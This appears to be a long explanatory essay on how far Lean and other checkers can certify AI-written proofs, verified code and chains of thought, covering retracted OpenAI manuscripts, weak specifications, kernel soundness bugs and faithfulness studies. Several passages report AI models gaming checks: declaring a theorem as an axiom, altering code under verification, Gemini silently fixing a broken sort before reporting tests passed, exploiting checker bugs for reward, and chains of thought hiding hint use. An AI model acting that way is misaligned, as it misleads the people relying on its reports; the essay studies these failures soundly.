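The text of a manuscript is less reliable than its theorem, and more than half of the main results had no Lean proof. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction on which the other two depended. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the problems, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says that outside experts detected the error.

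A faithful formalisation would have caught the wrong sign, because the step containing it would have failed. But a model that only had to pass Lean's check might have corrected the sign or proved the result another way, and left the mistake in the text, as happened with the wrong factorisation of p(x).

Independent readers have reviewed little of the collection so far. Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Seven seemed relevant to him and Lean had verified only one, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, and worries mainly about those without a Lean proof.

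### The model's route

A Lean file contains even less information about how the model found its argument. OpenAI published abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the 372 families. It did not publish the prompts, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

It is difficult to tell from the Lean code how the model found a proof, because the code was written afterwards. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which describes a smaller release in August, says that the model found the arguments, people then prepared manuscripts with its help, and the model formalised them afterwards. The release included the model's narration of its thinking, but according to the description quoted by Willison (2026), this is a document in which a model "reconstructs how the proof came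 together" from reasoning that OpenAI did not publish. The narration is therefore separate from the original reasoning, the manuscript and the Lean proof, and Lean has checked only the Lean proof.

Even the people who ran the search can misjudge how it reached a proof. Several groups of experts told *Scientific American* that the Navier–Stokes proof does not seem to follow the approach of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, although OpenAI said it did. The mathematician Gonzalo Cao-Labora suggested that the company had published the proof before understanding it. The Lean check would give the same result whichever account is right.

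In November the order was reversed when a committee of physicists released Lean code for OpenAI's claimed result on Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, but held back the 1,147-page explanation. According to the blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, other groups were using AI agents to derive explanations from the code within hours. Such an explanation may help readers understand the formal proof, though somebody has to check that it describes the code correctly. It can't show that the model originally reasoned that way. The post also disputes what the code proves, arguing that the official problem description explicitly excludes this kind of existence result.

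A person can be in the same position with their own theorem. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and released the proof as Lean code. He chose the approach, and Claude supplied key steps that he did not yet fully follow. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* quotes his warning that his summary of those parts "might make zero sense". James Maynard of Oxford was nevertheless 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct.

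## AI-written code with proofs: specification, axioms and checker

If an AI model supplies a program with a proof that it works, the user can run a checker on the proof instead of reading the program or the proof. The checker confirms that the program meets a particular specification, which is the formal statement of what the program must do.

A specification usually has a precondition, which describes the allowed inputs, and a postcondition, which relates the output to the input. For a program f, the theorem has the form

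```
∀x. Pre x → Post x (f x)
```

In Lean, programs are terms too, so f appears in the statement and the proof is an ordinary proof term. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The author writes preconditions after `requires` and postconditions after `ensures`, and Dafny translates the code and these clauses into formulas for Z3, an automatic solver. The author adds hints where Z3 can't finish a proof alone but doesn't write a proof term, so acceptance depends on Z3 and Dafny's translation instead of a small kernel.

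### Why the user need not trust the producer

Computer scientists designed such checks for producers they had no reason to trust. One line of work concerns certifying algorithms, which Ross McConnell, Kurt Mehlhorn, Stefan Näher and Pascal Schweitzer surveyed in 2011. A certifying algorithm returns a witness with each answer, which makes the answer easy to check. Suppose a program claims that the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21, and returns the numbers −3 and 7 as its witness. The user checks three equations:

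```
1071  =  51 × 21
 462  =  22 × 21
  21  =  (−3) × 1071 + 7 × 462
```

By the first two, 21 divides both numbers. By the third, anything that divides both 1,071 and 462 also divides 21, so no common divisor is larger. The user doesn't need to know whether the program ran Euclid's algorithm, tried every candidate or guessed. The program may contain a bug, as long as the bug didn't affect this answer.

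A witness of this kind covers one answer at a time. George Necula's proof-carrying code, which he presented in 1997, covers every run of a program before the first one. He and Peter Lee tried it on packet filters, small programs that an operating system runs to select network traffic. The operating system may not know who wrote the filter, and a bad one could overwrite its memory. The method has four steps:

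1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, for example that a filter may read only the packet and write only to its own scratch memory.
2. The producer writes the machine code and a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The recipient computes a formula from the code it has received. If the formula is true, the code is safe.
4. The recipient checks that the enclosed proof proves this formula, and then runs the code.

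The recipient computes the formula itself, so a proof about some other program is useless. If someone alters the code or the proof in transit, either the check fails or the code is still safe. Necula wrote the proofs in a typed lambda calculus, so the last step is checking the type of a term.

The check's result doesn't depend on the producer's skill or honesty. This makes the check useful, but it also means the result gives no information about either. Passing the check shows only that the code meets the safety policy, which a packet filter can do even if it selects entirely the wrong packets.

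### Sorting by returning nothing

Suppose we ask a model for a program f that sorts a list of numbers, and our specification demands only an ordered output:

```
∀xs. Sorted (f xs)
```

A list is sorted if no entry is larger than the next one. The model submits a program that ignores its input and returns the empty list. The empty list has no entries to be out of order, so the proof is trivial and the checker correctly accepts it.

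We could add that the output must be as long as the input, but then a list of zeros would do. We could ask instead that the input and output contain the same numbers, but then a program could turn [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2]. The condition we want is that every number occurs equally often in both, or in other words that the output is a permutation of the input:

```
∀xs. Sorted (f xs) ∧ Perm xs (f xs)
```

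For the model's program, the second part becomes ∀xs. Perm xs []. This is false when xs is [3], because 3 occurs once in the input and never in the output. A consistent system has no proof of a false instance like this one, so the checker will reject any term the model submits as a proof.

The two conditions together determine the output for every list of numbers, but not how a program computes it. Insertion sort satisfies them, and so does a program that tries permutations until it finds an ordered one. On a list of twenty entries, the second program might have to try more than two quintillion permutations.

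A precondition can also make a theorem empty. In this Lean example, g may be any program whatever:

```
theorem g_ok (xs : List Nat) (h : xs.length < 0) :
    Sorted (g xs) ∧ Perm xs (g xs) :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero _)
```

No list has fewer than zero entries. The library lemma `Nat.not_lt_zero` contradicts h, and `absurd` derives the conclusion from that contradiction without using the definition of g, so even a program that sorts backwards can be proved correct under this precondition. Lean's linter for unused hypotheses gives no warning because the proof uses h.

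Real contradictions are harder to spot. For example, one condition might require a list of more than 256 bytes and another might forbid repeated entries, which is impossible because a byte has only 256 possible values. In a Lean file, the conflicting assumptions may also appear some distance above the theorem. Rute (2025) mentions that placing inconsistent variables before a theorem is a simple way for an AI system to make a proof look believable, though he had rarely seen such tricks.

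We can rule out a contradictory precondition by exhibiting one input that satisfies it. Anyone who calls the program from other verified code will also discover the contradiction, because they have to prove the precondition for their own input and can't. They will discover a weak postcondition too if their proof needs a property that the theorem doesn't supply. Neither problem is exposed this way if no other verified code calls the program.

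### Benchmarks for verified code

Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, test specifications in much the way programmers test code. Their benchmark contains 189 Lean tasks, each with a description, a program, a specification and a set of tests. One task is to remove the entry at position k of an array, counting from 0. The precondition is that k is smaller than the array's length. For the input [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] with k = 2, the correct output is [1, 2, 4, 5], and each part of the postcondition excludes a different mistake:

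| Part of the postcondition | Wrong output it excludes |
|---|---|
| the output has one entry fewer than the input | [1, 2, 4] |
| entries before position k stay the same | [2, 2, 4, 5] |
| later entries move one place to the left | [1, 2, 4, 4] |

If a model's specification leaves out the last part, it will accept [1, 2, 4, 4], and the test will reveal the gap. The median task has five correct examples and twelve incorrect ones. CLEVER, another Lean benchmark from 2025, has 161 problems and is stricter. A model's specification counts only if there is a Lean proof that it is equivalent to a reference specification the model hasn't seen.

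In the 2025 evaluation of VERINA, OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks and a sound and complete specification for 52.3%, but proved only 4.9% of the theorems in one attempt. Goedel-Prover-V2, a model trained for theorem proving, proved 11.2%. With up to 64 rounds of corrections based on Lean's error messages, the success rate rose to 20.1%. These models are now old, and later results are often much higher, but on different tasks. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested nine models, and *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly revises its proof hints in response to Dafny's errors.

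| Tasks | Number | What the model supplies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FVAPPS, in Lean | 4,006 | code and proof | 38.0% for GPT-5, 41.8% for all nine models together |
| VERINA tasks, in Verus (for Rust) | 157 | code and proof | 46.8% for all nine together |
| VERINA tasks, in Dafny | 157 | code and proof | 87.3% for all nine together |
| DafnyBench | 782 | hints for existing code | 92.7% for AxDafny |

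The difference comes partly from the tools, since Z3 finds many of the Dafny proofs by itself, and partly from the task, since DafnyBench supplies a finished program that is known to be provable. A high success rate also means less when nobody has checked the specifications. Ye and colleagues point out that a fully automated pipeline generated the FVAPPS specifications without human validation.

Specifications are getting longer. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) trains models on DafnyBench and on SWE-Proof, which has 500 tasks based on a benchmark of real software repairs. The median specification is 16 lines long in DafnyBench and 117 in SWE-Proof. Somebody has to understand a specification of that length to know what an accepted program does.

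### Verified code without a specification

A verifier's acceptance rate can be almost perfect even when there is hardly any specification. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced a published pipeline in which a model writes Dafny code that is then translated into Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on three sets of programming exercises and looked at what Dafny had accepted:

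| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted code with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted code with a postcondition that refers to a separate specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

About nine in ten accepted programs had no postcondition for Dafny to prove. Dafny still checked properties such as termination and array bounds. The pipeline's prompt includes an example with no postcondition, followed by a few test cases written as `expect` statements. Dafny assumes these statements are true during verification and checks them only when the program runs. Because the model followed this example, Vempaty and colleagues blame the way people report such results, not the pipeline.

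The middle row is the strongest evidence in the table. The last row comes from a test that checks whether a postcondition contains a name from the specification file. A good postcondition that uses no such name fails the test, while one that refers to a property that is always true passes.

Vempaty and colleagues also examined their own pipeline, VCG, which rejects code unless a postcondition refers to the specification. On two benchmarks, 11.5% and 14.8% of its verified Rust programs still failed hidden tests. A faulty test or translation could cause a failure, but a weak specification is an obvious possible cause. In their example, a program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification, `MaxCorrect`, requires only that the result is not negative, so the program may return 0 for [5, 3, 7]. One of the benchmarks, VeriContest, includes a check that would find this error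 by turning the postcondition into a program and running it on wrong answers, as VERINA does. On the 687 VeriContest problems that came from LeetCode, VCG succeeded end to end in 7.8% of attempts. The best published rate was 5.5%, for GPT-5.5, but the procedures differed too much for a fair comparison.

Models can also change what they were asked to verify. In DafnyBench-style tasks, the model usually returns the whole program with hints added, so it can alter the code. *DafnyPro* (2026) shows a model changing how a variable is initialised, and notes that earlier checks for such changes miss some cases. It therefore parses the result, removes the hints and compares the rest with the original. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* does the same for specifications, so it catches a model that weakens, strengthens, drops or adds a clause. These comparisons show that the model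 worked on the problem it was given, but not that the specification was a good one.

A specification may be precise and still leave out something users care about. Ten AI agents built and verified lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib, as kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* recounts. Lean (2026) presents its main theorem, which amounts to this:

```
size data ≤ max   →
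    decompress (compress data level) max = ok data
```

The theorem is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original at any compression level, provided the original fits within the size limit. A compress function that returns its input unchanged, paired with a decompress function that returns any input within the limit, would satisfy this theorem without compressing anything. The agents' program also passed the library's test suite, which is separate evidence that it works.

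The theorem doesn't cover files that compress did not produce, such as a damaged or malicious download. A search for faults in lean-zip found two bugs, neither in the proved code. One, in a part that had no specification, allowed a denial-of-service attack. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that Lean programs need in order to run. The proofs assume that this code is correct.

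### The case that proofs can be sloppy

Quinn and von Hippel's January 2026 essay, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs*, argues against the idea that a formal proof protects users from careless AI output. As an example of a model quietly answering a different question, they describe asking an early version of Gemini to write tests for an insertion sort that they had deliberately broken. Gemini first corrected the program, then ran its tests on the corrected version and reported that every test passed. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, considers this behavior particularly insidious in mathematics, where a model may prove an easier statement without showing that it is equivalent to the original.

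Quinn and von Hippel also ask how much of the world a specification should include. A proof about C code may rely on assumptions about the compiler and the chip, and a proof about a nuclear reactor's controller may need a description of the reactor. Including these makes the theorem more informative but longer, and people then have to review a description of a compiler or a reactor instead of a program. Without them, the proof may depend on assumptions that fail in practice. RowHammer, an attack that changes data in a memory chip by repeatedly reading nearby cells, violated an assumption that few people had thought to write down.

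Their argument about axioms is less convincing for Lean. They warn that a model may use the axiom of choice to simplify a proof and so spoil it for someone who wanted an executable algorithm. But Lean discards proofs when it compiles a program, so a proof about a sorting function can use choice without affecting the function. Choice becomes a problem when the author uses it to define the function's output, and Lean then requires the definition to be marked noncomputable.

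One commenter on the essay wrote that Lean's weaknesses come from a lack of effort rather than any fundamental difficulty, and that a proof assistant is still much closer to resisting manipulation than other systems one might train an AI against. He also believed that Lean's kernel had no known holes, which was no longer true by the summer. He writes his main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, so that any mistakes in them are his own. Another commenter proposed writing software directly in Lean, which removes the need to show that a formal model matches some Python program. Quinn and von Hippel accept much of this. They work on secure program synthesis and expect progress from better ways of finding out what users want and from stronger proof checkers.

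### What Lean's developers recommend

Acceptance means that a term proves a statement, given certain definitions and axioms, according to a certain checker. Any of these can be wrong while the others are fine. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes two situations. An honest author may make mistakes but is trying to produce a valid proof. Malicious code goes out of its way to mislead the user or exploit a bug. The guide includes AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the second category. It recommends a series of increasingly strict checks:

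| Check | What it adds | What the user still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| blue check marks in the editor | catches unfinished proofs and honest bugs in tactics | the imported libraries and their axioms |
| the list of axioms | catches gaps in earlier lemmas and custom axioms | the honesty of the libraries' authors |
| lean4checker, which runs stored proofs through the kernel again | catches programs that add a theorem without a kernel check | that no code has attacked the computer or changed how Lean reads the statement |
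| Comparator | protects against such attacks | Lean's logic, the kernel, Comparator itself, its sandbox and the user's own statement |

The axioms need a separate check. A kernel accepts any custom axiom as long as the proof applies it with the right types, according to a reply in the Rocq forum thread *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?* A model could therefore declare the theorem itself as an axiom and cite it. Rute allows that an axiom may sometimes stand for an important earlier result that is too hard to formalise, but thinks each one makes a proof twice as hard to trust. Lean's native evaluation, which accepts the output of compiled code, also appears in the list as an axiom. Neither lean4checker nor Comparator can check proofs that use it, because they don't have access to Lean's compiler.

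Comparator is for users who expect a determined cheat, for example in a competition with prize money. The user writes a file called Challenge, which states the theorem and leaves the proof blank. The other party supplies a file called Solution, with the same theorem and a proof. According to Lean's *Comparator*, the program then does the following:

1. It builds both files in a sandbox, a restricted environment that keeps their code away from the rest of the computer, and exports the resulting terms.
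2. It checks that the theorem in Solution has the same statement as the one in Challenge, and that every definition used in the statement is the same too.
3. It checks that the proof uses only axioms on the user's list.
4. It runs the exported terms through Lean's kernel, and through a second checker, nanoda, if the user asks for this.

The second step would catch the library that defined "safe p" as p = p, as well as any contradictory assumption that the Solution file contained before the theorem. The user must not have compiled the Solution file beforehand, because compiling a Lean file can run arbitrary code, which could have edited the Challenge.

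Some challenges leave a definition blank as well, and these are easier to cheat. Lean's documentation gives an example like this one:

```
def Answer : Prop := sorry
theorem challenge : RiemannHypothesis ↔ Answer := sorry
```

The solver is supposed to replace the first `sorry` with True or False and then prove the theorem. But a solver can define Answer as RiemannHypothesis, so the theorem states only that the Riemann hypothesis holds if and only if it holds. The proof takes one step, and Comparator accepts it. According to the documentation, users should therefore have an additional verifier, possibly a person, check such solutions.

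Comparator doesn't detect the flaw in the first sorting specification either. If the Challenge requires only an ordered output, a program that always returns the empty list will pass every step.

### Kernels that accepted false theorems

In the summer of 2026, people using AI systems found several ways to make Lean accept a contradiction, from which any theorem follows. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers fixed it on 22 July. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), this attack required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had simpler ways to cheat. The attack did not affect people who used Comparator.

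On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. But the proof was invalid, because Lean's kernel had failed to check part of a definition. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers had a fix an hour later, according to the post-mortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

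Nanoda made the check that was missing from the official kernel, but it accepted the disproof because of an unrelated bug. Its developers had fixed that bug a week before the report, and Kumar's proof passed only in the older version. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that one proof can exploit separate bugs in two checkers, so a second checker protects users only if they keep it up to date. Lean4Lean had the same fault as the official kernel because it copies the kernel's treatment of the relevant definitions.

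It isn't clear how the AI system came to produce a proof that got past both. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested that the two bugs surfaced together because models had recently become good enough to find them.

The developers then reviewed the kernel more widely. Lean's release of 10 August fixed another soundness bug that affected Comparator users unless they also ran an external checker. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, using the company's internal models, reported three more ways to prove a contradiction, which the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) fixed on 21 August. The table compares these with the Collatz bug:

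| Fault in the official system | nanoda | Lean4Lean |
|---|---|---|
| missing check (Collatz) | did not share it, but an older version accepted the proof | shared it |
| stored results of equality tests | rejected the false proofs | not stated |
| test for whether a type is a proposition | accepted the false proof | probably did not share it |
| memory error in the runtime | unaffected | not stated |

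The table gives little support for assuming that checkers fail independently. If they did, two checkers that each accepted one bad proof in a thousand would both accept only one in a million. But two checkers can contain the same copied code or the same mistake, and an attacker can look for a proof that defeats both. A second checker still caught some of the false proofs and made the attacker work harder on the others.

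A false theorem can also appear without any fault in the kernel. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean's blue check marks next to a short, nonsensical proof. The company had found the bug responsible, in a low-level function for handling text, while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. The bug affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1.

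Other systems have such problems too. *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on the blog Machine Logic, points out that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. Quinn and von Hippel counted 83 reports with the label "false" in Agda's public bug list, nine of them still open. A participant in the forum thread notes that a Rocq user can corrupt the program's memory, after which its verdicts are meaningless.

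These bugs matter less for ordinary mathematics. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), Selsam's three attacks needed deliberately constructed input and do not matter for developments that only process their own code. They matter more for an AI system in training when its reward depends on the checker accepting its proofs. A false proof that passes then gets the same reward as a real one, and training will favour whatever method produced it. A weak specification is easier to exploit, since the model then needs only a poor program and a correct proof.

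The developers now keep false proofs as tests in the Lean Kernel Arena, a site that runs many checkers on the same input. One entry, *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, records that official Lean versions from 4.28.0 to 4.33.0 accepted a proof that independent checkers rejected. Anyone who relied on one of those versions can recheck the old proofs with a repaired kernel.

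## Attempts to certify the reasoning steps of a language model

Before giving a proof, a language model usually writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. A proof checker examines only the proof. But the chain of thought looks like a record of reasoning, and several research groups have tried to check it directly.

Consider a problem from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. A raspberry bush has 6 clusters of 20 fruit each and 67 individual fruit. How many raspberries are there? A model writes "6 × 20 = 120, 120 + 67 = 187" and answers 187. A certificate for this output could mean any of three things:

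- The written steps are valid, so 187 follows from the problem.
- The written steps caused the answer.
- A particular model, run on this question, really produced this text.

The claims that a model's reasoning steps are valid, that they caused its answer, and that the model ran do not imply one another. A model that remembers the answer from its training data may add valid steps that had no influence on the answer. A model that miscalculates 6 × 20 as 130, and therefore answers 197, has an invalid step that did cause its answer. In both cases the provider could truthfully certify that the model ran.

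### Typed chain-of-thought

Perrier (2025), in *Typed Chain-of-Thought*, applies the Curry-Howard correspondence to such texts. GPT-5 writes its solution as a small program in which every number has a type and a unit. The rules include

```
Extract-Number   :  String → ℚ
Compute-Add      :  ℚ × ℚ → ℚ
Compute-Mul      :  ℚ × ℚ → ℚ
Therefore        :  ℚ → Answer
```

where ℚ is the type of rational numbers. Units have their own rules. For example, the program may add dollars to dollars, but not dollars to a count of objects.

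The checker then builds a graph with one kind of node for values and another for applications of rules. For the raspberries, arrows lead from 6 and 20 into a multiplication, from there to 120, from 120 and 67 into an addition, and from there to 187. The checker measures how many steps meet the preconditions of their rules, how many operations have consistent units, and whether a path leads from the numbers in the problem to the answer. Two gates use these measurements to decide whether to accept a solution:

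| | Relaxed gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|
| steps that meet their preconditions | at least 30% | at least 80% |
| operations with consistent units | not checked | at least 80% |
| numerical consistency | not checked | required |
| path from the problem to the answer | required | required |

An earlier passage of the paper gives other thresholds, but the results use these. A ten-step solution with seven invalid steps can pass the relaxed gate if a path remains.

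Another of Perrier's examples shows how the gates differ. Joseph spends $500 in May and $60 less in June, so he spends $940 in total. The program labels the 60 as a count, so one of its two operations subtracts a count from dollars. The answer is right, but the strict gate rejects the solution while the relaxed gate accepts it. According to the paper, a step that fails its type check drops out of the graph, but in this example the faulty subtraction stays in the graph as part of the path.

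The method samples several solutions to a question, discards those that fail the gate, and returns the most common answer among the rest. If none pass, it gives no answer.

How close is this to a proof? In Lean, the type of an accepted term is the theorem it proves. Here the finished program has a type like ℚ, and read as a proposition, ℚ is provable by writing down any number at all. Nothing in the type mentions raspberries. Suppose GPT-5 had added the clusters to the fruit:

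```
6 + 20   =  26   [count]
26 + 67  =  93   [count]
```

Both operations have numbers as inputs, the units are all counts, the sums are correct, and a path leads to 93. Both gates would accept this wrong solution by the published criteria. To exclude it, the type would have to express what the question asks, and someone would have to translate the question into that type.

### The GSM8K test

Perrier reports results for 199 questions with three samples each. GPT-5 got 19.6% right when it gave only answers, without steps. With the typed programs, the figures were as follows:

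| | Relaxed gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|
| questions answered correctly | 69.8% | 54.3% |
| accepted runs with the right answer | 87.2% (511 of 586) | 91.6% (471 of 514) |
| rejected runs with the right answer | 40.9% (251 of 614) | 42.4% (291 of 686) |
| questions with at least one accepted run | 140 | 112 |

The answer-only baseline lacks both written steps and certification, so the gain of 50 percentage points over it doesn't measure the effect of certification alone. A fairer comparison is with typed programs whose answers all count in the vote, accepted or not. Perrier reports 35.7% for that version, which reduces the gain to 34 points.

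Even that comparison is doubtful, because the numbers are inconsistent. Three samples for each of 199 questions make 597 runs, but the table covers 1,200. With three samples per question, the 140 questions that had an accepted run could have had at most 420 accepted runs, not 586. The total would fit 200 questions with six runs each, or 400 with three, but the paper explains neither. Also, 762 of the 1,200 runs (63.5%) gave the right answer. If these runs came in groups of three, at least 45% of the questions must have had two or more right answers, and a majority vote would have got all of those questions right. The reported 35.7% must therefore come from different runs or a different procedure.

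Accepted and rejected runs differ enough in accuracy that the gates probably help predict which answers are right. This may be partly because easy questions lead to both tidy programs and right answers. About two in five rejected runs were also right, so GPT-5 often reached the right answer without producing a solution the checker would accept.

### What a typed path leaves open

Perrier makes a stronger claim, that a well-typed trace certifies "computational faithfulness", meaning that it reflects the computation behind the answer. The evidence is that the typed programs matched GPT-5's ordinary chain of thought fully in 43% of cases, partially in 38% and poorly in 19%. But GPT-5 wrote both, and two texts by the same model can match without either describing how it found the answer. A typed path shows that the text contains a route to 187, but the model may have reached 187 another way.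 Perrier concedes in the same passage that the traces need not be "causally driving the underlying model", and suggests applying the method to a model's internal activations instead.

A simpler way to make sure that the steps cause the answer is to run the program and use its output, ignoring the model's own answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that translating a problem into symbols in this way avoids the difficulty for structured tasks but does not extend to open-ended reasoning. Running the program also does not explain why the model wrote that particular program.

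### Translating sentences into logic

Other checkers try to cover more than arithmetic. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to translate each written step into a formula of first-order logic. The solver Z3 then tests whether the formula follows from what the argument has already established. If it doesn't, the language model looks for a premise in the source document or in common sense that would make it follow.

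In an example from the VeriCoT paper, a child qualifies for a benefit if they are under 21 and live with a parent. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his father Bob. The step "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023" doesn't follow from these facts until VeriCoT adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. The solver Z3 can then derive the step, and later the conclusion that Charlie qualifies.

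If the step had wrongly put Charlie's age at "at most 15", it would not have contradicted this premise, although Feng and colleagues write that VeriCoT would have found a contradiction. The premise gives only an upper limit of 18, and a ten-year-old satisfies both. The wrong step doesn't follow from the premise, so VeriCoT would look for a further premise to support it. Its certificate is therefore only as reliable as the premises it adds. A language model judged between 84% and 93% of the common-sense premises acceptable, depending on the dataset.

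VeriCoT accepts only a minority of arguments. These are the results for chains of thought by Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Dataset | Arguments accepted | Right answers among accepted | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (facts and rules) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| LegalBench-SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

For the biomedical questions, VeriCoT's acceptance of an argument raises the chance of a right answer by only about three percentage points. An argument can also fail because VeriCoT's logic cannot express one of the argument's steps, which is not evidence that the step is wrong.

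*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) extracts the facts and constraints from a problem before it processes the chain of thought, because it might otherwise leave out a constraint that the solution violates. It then reruns the computations it can execute and uses a language model to judge whether each logical deduction follows. On GSM8K solutions that people had checked for errors, it accepted 9.7% of the faulty ones and rejected 11.4% of the correct ones.

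In another VeryTrace experiment, a model revised its solution after each error report. This raised the score of Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking on a 30-problem mathematics competition from 25 to 27. When a language model did the mechanical checks instead, the score was 25 again. The samples are too small to show much, but VeryTrace's advantage over other methods also shrank or disappeared on questions about family relationships, where there was almost nothing to calculate.

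### When the translator corrects the mistake

If a translator turns a wrong step into a correct formula, the logic checker will accept the formula and the mistake will stay in the text. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, measured how often this happens with translations into Lean. They took 12,784 steps from solutions that people had labelled as error-free and had GPT-5.2 alter each one to make it false. Eight systems translated both versions, and an automated prover tried to prove or refute the results. If the prover succeeds in proving the translation of a false step, the translator has almost certainly changed its meaning. (Other models judged that 97.8% of the alterations had worked.)

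One step involved the equation 3ˣ = 5. A translator called Kimina correctly declared x to be a real number in the original version of the step, but declared it to be a natural number in the altered version. No natural number satisfies the equation, so the assumptions became contradictory and the false conclusion followed from them.

All four translators trained specifically for Lean often corrected mistakes in this way. Goedel translated valid steps best, but it was also the most likely to repair invalid ones on the three harder datasets. When Cornish and colleagues created the errors with simple text substitutions instead of GPT-5.2, the share of altered steps that Goedel turned into provable statements rose by 9 to 11 percentage points on those datasets. The general-purpose models did better, especially Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Cornish and colleagues suggest that training translators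 to produce provable Lean has taught them to repair invalid steps instead of translating them faithfully.

This test misses translations that change the meaning but not the truth value. A translator that turned every valid step into 0 = 0 and every invalid one into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) therefore compares the meaning of whole statements. It uses a language model as the judge, and people check the verdicts. In the worst of eight systems, 87.2% of the Lean translations compiled, but only 57.7% also had the right meaning. The human checkers attributed 23.8 points of this 29.5-point gap to translation errors and the rest to the judge or other causes. The smallest gap among the eight systems was 1.3 points.

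Another check translates a sentence into logic, back into English and into logic again, then tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) uses disagreement between the formulas to locate and repair errors. The method needs no reference translation, but it misses errors that appear in both formulas. Some translation errors also make the conclusion easier to prove. One category in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) is a translation that adds the desired conclusion as an axiom.

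### Changing the text and watching the answer

Even a perfect translation shows only that the written steps are valid. Researchers test whether those steps caused the answer by changing something and running the model again.

One method is to ask a multiple-choice question once without a hint and once with one, such as "a professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this with six kinds of hint in 2025. The reasoning models they tested often acknowledged the hint in less than 20% of the cases where the models had used it, a figure that *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also cites. The averages were higher, at 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. A step checker could have accepted many of the explanations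 that didn't mention the hint, since an argument for C can be valid even if the model chose C for another reason.

Also in 2025, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues ran an experiment without planted hints, asking models whether X is larger than Y and, separately, whether Y is larger than X. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. By their measure, GPT-4o mini showed such unfaithful patterns in 13% of question pairs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking in 0.04%. Models that write long chains of thought also did better in hint experiments. *Lie to Me* reports that three such models were substantially more faithful than comparable models without such reasoning, though the study used only hints that invited the model to agree with the user.

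Researchers can also alter the steps. Tamera Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023 by cutting the chain of thought short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing it. In the raspberry problem, we could change "6 × 20 = 120" to "6 × 20 = 130" and let the model continue. If it answers 197, it used the altered step. If it answers 187, it may have ignored the text, or it may have corrected the mistake without mentioning it. Removing the steps helps distinguish these cases, because a model that still answers 187 didn't need them.

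The result depends on the task. A model can add 2 and 3 regardless of the text it writes, but it may need to write down the intermediate results of a long calculation. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* studies how difficulty affects this by inserting errors into the written reasoning. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that a chain of thought can be highly informative despite the failures in hint experiments, because it is harder for a model to hide reasoning that it has to write down.

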